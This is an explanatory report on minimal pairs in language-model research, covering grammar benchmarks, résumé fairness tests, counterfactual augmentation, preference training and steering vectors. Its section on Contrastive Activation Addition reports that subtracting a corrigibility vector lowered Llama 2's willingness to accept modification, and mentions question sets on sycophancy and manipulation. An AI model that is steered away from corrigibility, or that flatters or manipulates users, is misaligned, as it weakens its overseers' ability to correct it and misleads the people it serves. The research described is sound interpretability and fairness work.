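# Minimal pairs in activation steering, preference learning and debiasing

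## What a minimal pair is and four ways to use one

A minimal pair is two texts meant to differ in one respect and match in all others. The term comes from linguistics, where researchers use pairs such as "pat" and "bat" to show that /p/ and /b/ are separate sounds in English, because swapping them changes the word's meaning. Researchers who work on language models use minimal pairs in four ways. They average over pairs to compute vectors that change a model's behaviour, train models further on pairs of better and worse answers, add pairs to training data to break false correlations, and use pairs to test whether a model treats two people alike.

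Each use relies on much the same reasoning. If two texts differ in only one respect, any difference in how the model processes them must come from that respect. The conclusion is less reliable if the texts also differ in other ways, which is harder to avoid than it looks.

### Pairs of sentences

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates which token comes next. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To score a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, or adds up their logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

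$$\log p(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Here $s$ is a sentence of $N$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_N$, and the sum is its log-probability. Each term is zero or negative, so extra tokens tend to lower the sum, as do rare words. Neither effect depends on whether the sentence is grammatical, so the log-probability of a single sentence is weak evidence of whether a model has learned a grammatical rule.

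In the minimal pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", only the first sentence is grammatical, but both have the same length and almost the same words. If a model gives the first a higher log-probability, subject-verb agreement is the likely reason. Marvin and Linzen introduced this method in 2018 to evaluate language models systematically, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026).

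*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is the best-known collection. It holds 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set isolates one contrast in English grammar. One set covers words like "ever", which fit only in certain contexts, and pairs "The truck has clearly tipped over" with the ungrammatical "The truck has ever tipped over". Linguists wrote the templates, and a script filled them with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The script sometimes produced odd sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both members of the pair are then equally odd, so the oddity doesn't affect the comparison. Twenty people checked five pairs from each set. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and single judgements matched it 88.6% of the time.

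"Same length, one word changed" describes how to make a minimal pair but doesn't quite define one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) provides a definition. It treats every string of words as the result of two hidden variables: a message $m$ that someone wants to express, and a variable $g$ that is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error.

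$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

A string can be improbable because it contains an error or because people rarely have reason to express its message. Two strings $s$ and $s'$ form a minimal pair if $s$ is the grammatical way to express a message $m$, $s'$ is ungrammatical but $m$ is still by far its most likely message, and a single error turns $s$ into $s'$. For example, "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" form a minimal pair, but "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerges" do not, because they differ by more than one error. Since both strings in a minimal pair express the same message, its probability $P(m)$ is the same for both, and the error accounts for the remaining difference in the strings' probabilities.

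Hu and colleagues also give an example of how this goes wrong. Changing one word turns the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself" into the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". Yet a model could reasonably give the second sentence a higher probability, because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". The rarity of the name is a confounder, meaning something that varies along with the thing under study and also affects the outcome. In this report's terms, grammar is the *intended contrast* of this pair, and the rarity of the name is an *off-target difference*.

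Their experiments, on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, suggest how much the matching contributes. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, an early and a more recent language model, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after correcting for length or word frequency. Critics had taken this poor separation as evidence against the models, because people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues reply that the messages sentences convey vary so much in probability that they would swamp the effect of grammar even in a model that had learned the grammar well. That seems right as a defence of the measurement, though it does not show that models judge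 grammar the way people do.

### One pair of job applications

Unlike grammar pairs, most of the pairs that matter for steering, training and fairness don't have a right member and a wrong one. For example, two job applications can have the same work history, education and skills, word for word, and differ only in whether the applicant is Emily Walker (she/her) or Ryan Allen (he/him). The names come from *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models assess résumés.

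The most obvious use of a minimal pair is to test for fairness. Social scientists have long sent matched fictitious applications to real employers and counted the replies, and the same design works on a model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had models assess 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. The aim is to estimate a *counterfactual*, which here is how the model would have answered if the same applicant had had another name. No one can observe that for a real applicant, so the second profile stands in for it.

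The same two applications can also supply a steering vector. A language model computes its output in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A researcher runs many pairs like Emily's and Ryan's through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages them separately for the women's and the men's versions, and subtracts one average from the other. Work history and skills contribute equally to both averages and cancel, ideally leaving a direction associated with gender. Adding this vector to the model's activations at run time pushes the model towards one gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) computed directions for race and gender from short synthetic scenarios, then moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups so that race and gender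 would not sway the hiring decision.

For the third use, suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model, that is, to continue its training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The examples are past applications, labelled "interview" or "reject", and men received more than their share of interviews. A man's name is then a *spurious feature*: it goes with the right answer in the data but does not determine it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out what such a feature does to a model that has learned its training data perfectly. They assume that, among examples with the same label, the spurious feature varies independently of the content that matters. The model's log-odds for "interview" (the logarithm of the probability of "interview" divided by that of "reject") are then the log-odds that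 the relevant content warrants, plus a constant that depends only on the value $s$ of the spurious feature:

$$\lambda(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid \text{interview})}{P(s\mid \text{reject})}$$

Suppose men sent 80% of the applications labelled "interview" and 50% of those labelled "reject". A man's name then adds log(0.8/0.5), about 0.47, to the log-odds of an interview, and a woman's name adds log(0.2/0.5), about −0.92. The gap is 1.39, so the same work history has four times the odds of an interview under Ryan's name as under Emily's. If the training set also includes a copy of each application with the other gender's name and pronouns but the original label, men's names make up half of each class and both constants become zero.

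This remedy is called group-term swapping. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) applies it to sentences that contain a pronoun and an occupation. For example, it pairs "So the president's position is clear and she will not back down" with a copy that uses "he". The arithmetic above holds only if the swap changes every sign of gender. If Emily's application mentions a women's chess club and the copy under Ryan's name still mentions it, some of the correlation remains.

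The fourth use is preference training, which requires changing the pair. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one *chosen* and one *rejected*, and training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does this by comparing the model with a reference copy of itself.) If the prompt were "Write a sample application for this engineering job", with Ryan's application as the chosen answer and Emily's as the rejected one, the model would learn to write applications from men, which is presumably not the goal. It makes more sense to put Emily's application in the prompt and use two assessments of her as the answers. The assessments are identical except that one calls her "technically strong", as her record supports, and the other calls her "supportive". Training with the first as the chosen answer pushes the model towards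 describing her by her record.

### Should the output change?

These uses differ in whether the members of the pair are inputs to the model or answers to one prompt, and in whether the model's output should change between them.

| Use | The two members are | Should the output change across the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | inputs | Yes, if one adds the vector; no, if one removes the direction |
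| Preference training | answers to one prompt | The model should favour one member over the other |
| Training set | inputs with labels | No for group-term swapping; yes for edits that change the correct label |
| Fairness test | inputs | Usually no |

The answer to the second question determines whether a model learns to respond to a difference or ignore it. A *label-preserving* pair, such as Emily and Ryan with the same label, teaches the model to ignore the difference because both members should receive the same output. A *label-changing* pair teaches it to respond to the difference. For example, if someone edits Emily's application so that she lacks the engineering licence the job requires, and changes the label to "reject", the model learns that the licence matters. Data extended with label-changing pairs are called counterfactually augmented data.

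The words of a pair alone do not show which kind it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested language software with name swaps of both kinds. Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a tweet that praises an airline employee should not change the sentiment. When the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, changing a name in both questions should not change the answer, but changing it in only one should turn duplicates into non-duplicates. Two models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the tests that changed the name in both questions, and 35.1% and 30.1% of those that changed it in only one. Testing only for unwanted sensitivity to names would have missed the larger problem, which was too little sensitivity.

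When prompts differ in race or gender, deciding whether the answer should change becomes a matter of judgement. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and had a language model label them under a policy developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs the answer should stay the same (cooking instructions for a Black or a white user). In 379 it should change, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers, or when the attribute alters a health risk. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, it could reasonably do either. Demir and colleagues concede that these labels rest on contestable claims about when a person's group should matter. Wrong labels could teach a model to ignore sex in a question about heart disease, which would make its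 answers more uniform but its advice worse.

Pairs of answers make this sort of error less likely, because the training objective always favours one answer. They can still teach a model to ignore something, but only indirectly. The chosen answer is the assessment of Emily that sticks to her record, and the hope is that training on it makes the model less sensitive to her name.

### What a pair conveys, what else it carries, how far it reaches

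The four uses differ in what the model receives from the pair. In a fairness test, it receives two prompts but is not trained on them. In group-term swapping, it trains on the pair as two labelled examples. Preference training changes the model's weights in a direction that depends on how the two answers differ. Activation steering adds a vector computed from the pair to the model's activations, so the pair's text doesn't need to be in the prompt.

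The two sides of a pair can also differ in unintended ways. Names are a bad case because, as *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) acknowledges, they can signal age, class and region as well as gender and race. One of the edits in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) turns "Neil" into "Neila", a much rarer name, which raises the same problem as "Cordelia". Keita and colleagues measured the effect of one off-target difference. In their main experiment, all five models gave higher salary estimates to the men's versions of a résumé, by 1% to 3% on average, but those versions also used different descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" where the women's had "people manager". To separate the two effects, they took 300 résumés and paired men's names with the women's phrases and women's names with the men's. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted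 for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the phrases accounted for the rest.

Reach is the hardest of the three to predict. Karvonen and Marks derived their race direction from scenarios that did not mention colleges, yet neutralising it also reduced bias when a résumé signalled race only through a college, such as Howard or Georgetown. One of Demir and colleagues' training methods, which pushed a model towards the same next-token probabilities under both prompts of a pair, generalised less well. The model did well on tests with fixed answer options, but its free-form answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged.

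## How pairs are made and what differs between their members

Steering and training usually take hundreds or thousands of pairs, too many for most researchers to write one at a time, so they use templates, word lists, hired editors or language models. Each method holds some things fixed and lets others vary. The harm from an off-target difference depends largely on whether it is the same in every pair.

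### Six ways to make a pair

The most rigid method is a template with one slot for the attribute. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) had a language model list varied subjects and put each into a fixed sentence, which gave 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The two sentences always have the same subject and number of words, and differ only in the last word, where Zeng and colleagues recorded the activation. But "happy" and "sad" also differ in how common they are and which words they usually appear with, and these differences recur in every pair that uses them.

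Zeng and colleagues also needed pairs of images, which are much harder to make. For each pair, they generated a neutral picture and had an editing model make the person happier in one copy and sadder in another, with instructions to keep the same pose, framing and background. They checked every pair and redid the edits that failed, which were fewer than 5%. Both pictures in a pair came from the editing model, so any trace it leaves on every picture should appear in both and cancel out.

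A template holds constant only what its fixed part covers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses templates, but its example for formality pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". The medium and the reader change along with the formality, so a vector computed from such pairs might push a model towards emails as much as towards formal language.

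Researchers who start from existing text often swap words from a list. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) tried an earlier program of this kind on short biographies. It ignored context, so it turned "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also turned a woman called Laura into Anthony, who "discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself some Python", because "herself" wasn't on the list. The changed degree names add an off-target difference, and the leftover "herself", like the women's chess club in Emily's application, makes the intended contrast incomplete. Tokpo and Calders' own system looks for words that are improbable in their new context, blanks them out and has a language model fill the gaps.

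A human editor would catch both mistakes. Tokpo and Calders describe work by Qian and colleagues, who trained a rewriting model on pairs that people had written. In one example, "Torii chose to remain behind, pledging that he and his men would fight" is edited so that Torii becomes Tara and "he and his men" becomes "she and her men". The word "men" is unchanged because the edit concerns one person. Tokpo and Calders treat this as a limitation, and it is one if the goal is to balance gendered words in a training set. For testing how a model treats Torii, it seems right to keep "men". A less obvious problem is that the new name probably changes the person's apparent nationality too, since Torii is a Japanese surname and Tara is a first name. Human editing is also expensive, which keeps such datasets small, and each new language needs its own dataset.

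A language model can do the same editing cheaply. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of film reviews and change nothing else. One reviewer had given "the worst movie" a rating of 2. The rewrite called it "the best movie" but left the rating at 2, which no longer fit the review. The model also made changes it wasn't asked for, nearly always correcting typos, whichever attribute it was supposed to alter. *RATE* sorts the attributes of a text into three groups: the target, those the rewriter never touches (such as the language), and those it may change by accident (such as grammar). If only one member of a pair has been rewritten, only that member contains the accidental changes. *RATE* offsets them by rewriting the text a second time.

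Models have trouble changing a text just enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict, for example, whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, and then edit the description so that their own prediction would reverse. On the income data, 97% of the edits reversed the prediction, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the instructions asked for the smallest possible edit, only 36% worked. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the descriptions were tables written out as text, so the percentages may not carry over to current models editing ordinary prose. Models do also change prose too little. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that they often just insert "not", which frequently fails to change the label. They commonly change prose too much as well.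 In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) had a model reword passages while keeping every claim and qualification, and a review of 24 of the results found a possible unplanned change of meaning in 20.

Some side effects can be predicted and limited in advance. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to make polite prompts impolite and vice versa, to test how politeness affects the length of a model's answer. Changing a prompt's tone can also change its length, so the study set a hard limit on the difference in token count and adjusted for prompt length in its estimates.

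Researchers can make a pair by giving one model two opposite instructions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) produced preference data this way in *Just Say What You Want*. They asked a model for an answer worth 10 out of 10, then for an answer to the same question worth a lower score. They treated the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. In successive rounds of training they raised the lower score from 3 to 5 to 9, so that the model would have to learn finer distinctions. Because only the question is fixed, the answers can also differ in length, structure, facts and tone. Asking for a 9 instead of a 3 should narrow the gap in quality but may not narrow these other differences. Lightly revising an existing answer keeps far more of the text in common.

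Finally, researchers can collect two sets of texts separately and look for matches between them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took unsafe and safe answers from an existing dataset and recorded a model's activation at every token. For each token in an unsafe answer, they searched a batch of safe answers for the token with the most similar activation, and subtracted one activation from the other. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so if matching removes the token's contribution, the difference should mostly reflect the context. The method requires no rewriting, but it matches activations rather than whole texts, and the best available match may be poor. If the unsafe answers are about weapons and the safe ones about cooking, the difference will also reflect the topic.

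### Counting the changed words

A common check on a pair is to count how much of the text changed. The *Levenshtein distance* between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, counted in characters, words or tokens. Ten edits are a lot in a sentence and few in a report, so researchers usually divide by length. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the closeness of two texts $x$ and $x'$ as

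$$\text{closeness}(x,x')=1-\frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}$$

where $|x|$ is the length of $x$. Identical texts score 1. *Jaccard overlap* ignores word order and compares vocabularies instead: it is the number of distinct words that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in either. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a Jaccard overlap of 1, though their closeness, counted in words, is only 0.6.

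Neither number measures how much the meaning changed. One of Kaliutau's passages describes a sample of the mineral ringwoodite as "a ringwoodite inclusion holding roughly 1.5 percent water by weight". Replacing "roughly" with "exactly" changes one word in ten, so the closeness is 0.9 and the Jaccard overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. But if the true figure is 1.49 percent, the original is right and the edited version is wrong. The paraphrase "a ringwoodite inclusion whose weight is roughly 1.5 percent water" makes the same claim as the original but takes five word edits to reach, so its closeness is 0.5 and its overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Both measures rank the edited version as closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

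Much of the mismatch between the size of an edit and the change in meaning comes from short words that set the strength or scope of a claim. Replacing "often" with "always" rules out exceptions, as does replacing "some streams" with "all streams". Such an edit works very well for a pair meant to differ in certainty. In a pair meant to differ only in style, it would introduce a serious off-target difference that barely shows up in a count of changed words.

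Kalyvas and colleagues had ten models edit texts to reverse the models' own classifications, and also compared the texts' sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to summarise a sentence's meaning. Larger models succeeded far more often (the correlation with model size was 0.87), but size correlated only weakly with how close the edited text was to the original (0.32) and with embedding similarity (0.16). This suggests that how much of a text an edit preserves is largely separate from whether it changes the words that matter to the classification.

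One could instead ask a language model whether two texts mean the same, but Kaliutau found that this check is less reliable when the surrounding text has been reworded, which is where it would be most useful. He made one small change to the strength or scope of a claim in each of 80 passages and had four models judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. He tested each change twice, once in the original passage and once with the surrounding sentences reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 changes in the original passages and 60 of 77 in the reworded ones, and the other three models also did worse after rewording. In one case, DeepSeek's response identified a change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the text. Adding a short checklist of features to compare, such as qualifications and frequency, cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 of 78, but Gemma 4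 31B still wrongly approved 19 of 80.

### Which differences average out

Most uses of pairs combine many of them, so a flaw in a single pair may not matter. To see which flaws do, write the difference between the two members of pair $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$d_i = c + b + e_i$$

Here $c$ is the intended contrast, $b$ is the systematic off-target difference, which is the same in every pair, and $e_i$ is the difference peculiar to pair $i$, which averages to zero over the source of the pairs. The average over $n$ pairs is then

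$$\bar d = c + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

As $n$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and $\bar d$ approaches $c+b$. More pairs of the same kind do nothing about $b$.

For example, suppose a difference has three coordinates, for the concept, length and topic. The first pair's difference is (1, 0.5, 0.8) and the second's is (1, 0.5, −0.8). In both pairs the member that shows the concept is also longer, but their topics differ in opposite directions. The average is (1, 0.5, 0). To see how well it isolates the concept, take the cosine of its angle with the concept axis, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

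$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2+0^2}}\approx 0.89$$

Averaging the two pairs removed the topic and so raised the cosine from about 0.73 for either pair alone to 0.89. Ten thousand more pairs like these would still give 0.89, because the length difference is the same in every pair and doesn't cancel. It would cancel if the member that shows the concept were longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. The length differences would then be 0.5 and −0.5, and would average out as the topic does.

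Averaging can also preserve a topic difference if most pairs share it. If nine pairs in ten had a topic difference of 0.8 and the tenth had −0.8, the average would keep a topic term of 0.64 and the cosine would drop to about 0.78. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that averaged whole classes of text instead of matched pairs. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the steering vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. The steering score, which combines how well the output shows the concept with the output's fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583, but this requires knowing which direction to remove.

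When the prompts in each pair also differ systematically in a second attribute, the resulting direction can change that attribute too. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, compute a direction from pairs of prompts and add it to the text representation that guides an image generator. One set of prompts for age pairs "a young woman" with "a old man", so gender varies along with age. Making a person older with this direction also altered the person's apparent gender. To fix this, they wrote balanced prompts, "a young person" and "a old person", and averaged the representations of only the words for age. In their example images, the new direction changed age with much less effect on gender. They made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

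Even when balanced prompts remove gender from the text, the model may still infer it. If an image generator has learned to associate "old person" with men, the word "old" still carries some gender. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about fairness tests, which is that every edit is a compound treatment because it changes the wording as well as the attribute. Swapping a patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. This problem particularly affects counts of changed answers. Differences peculiar to each pair cancel in an average because some are positive and some negative, but they accumulate in a count because a change in either direction adds to the total.

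The surest way to deal with a known off-target difference is to keep it out of each pair. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) did this for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For each trait, it built 200 pairs of sentences, one showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level, and matched the two for length, topic and syntax. In the example above, this would keep the length and topic coordinates close to zero in every pair, so they would not need to cancel across pairs. But matching covers only the attributes someone thought of. A sentence that shows high agreeableness is probably also more pleasant than its partner, and matching for length, topic and syntax does not remove that difference.

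Strict matching also discards a lot of material. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLexSteer* that pairs often differ unintentionally in length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and the framing of the task. They built vectors to steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank", using pairs of clue lists for a guessing game. Both lists include clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", and each adds clues that fit only one, such as "teller" for "bank" and "bonds" for "treasury". GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Wang and colleagues then dropped pairs for faults such as a clue that gave the answer away, a length difference of more than two tokens, or content that largely repeated another pair. About 130 of the 500 remained. The length limit doesn't balance the remaining differences across pairs, so if the lists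 for "bank" were usually one token longer, the average difference would still include length.

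## Averaging pairs into a steering vector

A steering vector is the difference in activations between the two members of a pair, usually averaged over many pairs. Emily's and Ryan's applications, for example, give a steering vector for gender. When the model answers a new prompt, the researcher multiplies the vector by a strength and adds it to the model's activations, leaving the weights unchanged. Most methods record activations and add the vector in the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Methods differ in how they combine the pairs, and each requires choosing a layer, the token positions and the strength.

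### One pair

The simplest method, Activation Addition, needs only one pair. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed one of their vectors from the prompts "Love" and "Hate". If $h^{l}_{+,t}$ and $h^{l}_{-,t}$ are the activations for the two prompts at layer $l$ and token position $t$, the method changes the activation $h^{l}_t$ of a new prompt to

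$$h^{l}_t + c\,\bigl(h^{l}_{+,t}-h^{l}_{-,t}\bigr)$$

where $c$ is the strength. Because the subtraction goes position by position, the method pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens. It then adds the differences at the start of the new prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues chose the most compelling of three completions for examples like this.

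They also measured how the effect varied by layer in GPT-2-XL. They subtracted the activation for a blank space from the activation for "weddings", steered with the difference, and counted how often the text contained words about weddings. The effect was already present at the first layer, grew until layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, over 90% of completions contained such words, compared with about 2% without steering.

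With one pair, nothing averages out, so every off-target difference between "Love" and "Hate" goes into the vector. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs until they found some that worked, and also list vectors that failed.

### Many pairs and an answer letter

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour. Each pair consists of a two-option question followed by an answer letter. For example, one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A consents and option B declines. To make a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or changes, one member of the pair ends with "A" and the other with "B". Everything before the letter is identical. With $p_i$ for the question, $c_i^{+}$ for the letter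 that matches the behaviour and $c_i^{-}$ for the other letter, the vector at layer $L$ is

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[a_L(p_i,c_i^{+})-a_L(p_i,c_i^{-})\bigr]$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at the position of the letter.

A language model combines information from earlier tokens into the activation at each later one, so the activation at the letter "A" can reflect what option A stands for, such as corrigibility. Two observations support this. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after a letter, it usually justified that answer, even one it would not normally give. When they plotted the activations layer by layer, those in early layers separated only by letter, but about a third of the way through the model they began to separate by behaviour as well. For refusal, the change was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

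The members of such a pair differ in a single token, but that token is itself an off-target difference. Suppose the letter "A" contributes $\ell$ more to the activation than "B" does, whatever the question, and the behaviour contributes $c$. A pair in which A is the corrigible option then has the difference $c+\ell$, and a pair in which B is the corrigible option has $c-\ell$. If a fraction $q$ of the pairs have the corrigible option at A, the average is

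$$c+(2q-1)\,\ell$$

If A is always the corrigible option, the vector contains the whole letter difference, and adding it would make the model favour "A" in any multiple-choice test. A researcher testing it on questions with the same layout would mistake this for corrigibility. Randomising the letters brings $q$ close to one half, and using each letter in exactly half the pairs removes the term. Because the letter is what distinguishes the two members of a pair, the letter difference can only cancel across pairs.

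"Yes" and "No" need the same care, because "Yes" also expresses agreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses 36 sets of questions, some of which have "Yes" and "No" as answers. In the set on willingness to manipulate people, one item asks whether the model would say that it always communicates its true motives, and the manipulative answer is "No".

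Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 by adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt. The best layer was 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, and it worked better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information. They acknowledge that comparing layers at one fixed strength is a weakness of their search, because activations grow longer from layer to layer and different layers may need different strengths.

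To set the strength, they scaled the vectors for all behaviours to a common length, then tried different multipliers. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector with a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, changed little. The average probability of the sycophantic answer went from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. Larger multipliers made free-form answers noticeably worse, which limits how much steering can change a behaviour.

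### What the pairing contributes

The average of the paired differences is the same as the difference between the two averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\bigr)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{-}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how the texts are paired. As Braun notes, shuffling the negative texts so that each positive text has a random partner gives exactly the same vector.

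For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the concept and one for the topic. The positive texts have activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the negative texts have (0, 1) and (0, −1). Matching them by topic gives a difference of (1, 0) for both pairs. Matching them across topics gives differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2). Either way, the average is (1, 0), because each topic occurs once among the positive texts and once among the negative texts.

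So pairing helps this method only by balancing the two sets. If every text has a partner on the same topic, the topics are balanced automatically. Two separate collections with the same mix of topics, lengths and styles would do just as well, but random collections match only approximately. For any one coordinate, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2-2\,\mathrm{cov}(a^{+},a^{-})}{n}$$

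where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances on the two sides. Partners that share a topic tend to have similar activations, so their covariance is positive and the variance shrinks. If both variances are 1 and the correlation between partners is 0.8, the variance is $0.4/n$, against $2/n$ for two independent samples. Unmatched texts would then need five times the sample size for an equally precise vector.

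There is also an argument for averaging rather than combining the differences in some other way. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for the vector that brings negative activations closest to their positive partners. They measure closeness by the average squared distance

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{+}-h_{-}-v\|^2$$

The mean of the differences minimises the average squared distance to them, just as the mean of a list of numbers does. Im and Li call this vector optimal, which is true for this objective. But the objective only measures distances between activations, so it does not distinguish the intended contrast from a systematic off-target difference.

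### The direction in which the differences vary most

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, can compute its "reading vector" from the same differences in another way. As Im and Li describe it, the method takes the first principal component of the differences $d_i$, which is the direction of unit length along which they vary most:

$$v=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u\cdot(d_i-\bar d)\bigr)^2$$

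Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, which Contrastive Activation Addition uses as its vector. The formula subtracts $\bar d$ before computing a direction. If every pair had the same difference, which is the ideal case for averaging, the subtraction would leave nothing and the component would be undefined.

Pairing does matter here. In the two-coordinate example, pairs matched by topic give two identical differences, so there is no component. Mismatched pairs give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), which vary only in topic, so the component is the topic direction.

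One can avoid the first problem by not subtracting the average, or by reversing the sign of a random half of the differences so that they average to about zero. The matched texts then give the concept direction, but the mismatched ones still give the topic direction because they differ more in topic than in concept. A principal component also has no inherent sign, so one needs the labels to tell which end is positive.

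Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the same layer and tuning the strength separately for each method. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference did best for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, it gave the intended answer an average probability of 86%, against 64% for the principal component and 79% for a vector taken from a classifier trained to separate positive from negative activations. In their plot of the corrigibility data, the positive and negative activations differ in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component, which suggests why the principal component did worse. Their analysis assumes that the average has been subtracted, so the result may not carry over to versions that skip this step.

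The ranking was less clear for free-form answers. The mean difference did best for four of the seven behaviours, and the classifier's vector did best for the other three. On corrigibility, GPT-4's scores on a ten-point scale differed by 7.6 points between adding and subtracting the classifier's vector, but by only 2.3 points for the mean difference.

### How many pairs a stable vector needs

Braun measured how quickly the average converges as the number of pairs grows. For each of the 36 sets of questions, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs at layer 13 of the same Llama 2 model. He then drew 25 random subsets of each size from these pairs and compared their vectors with the reference. Most sets reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The rest converged more slowly because the difference vectors from their individual pairs pointed in more varied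 directions.

These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because each subset was part of the 500 pairs used to compute the reference vector. If the differences specific to each pair are independent, a cosine of 0.95 measured this way corresponds to about 0.91 with a vector from 500 new pairs. That is still close, so a few hundred pairs seem to be enough for questions of this kind.

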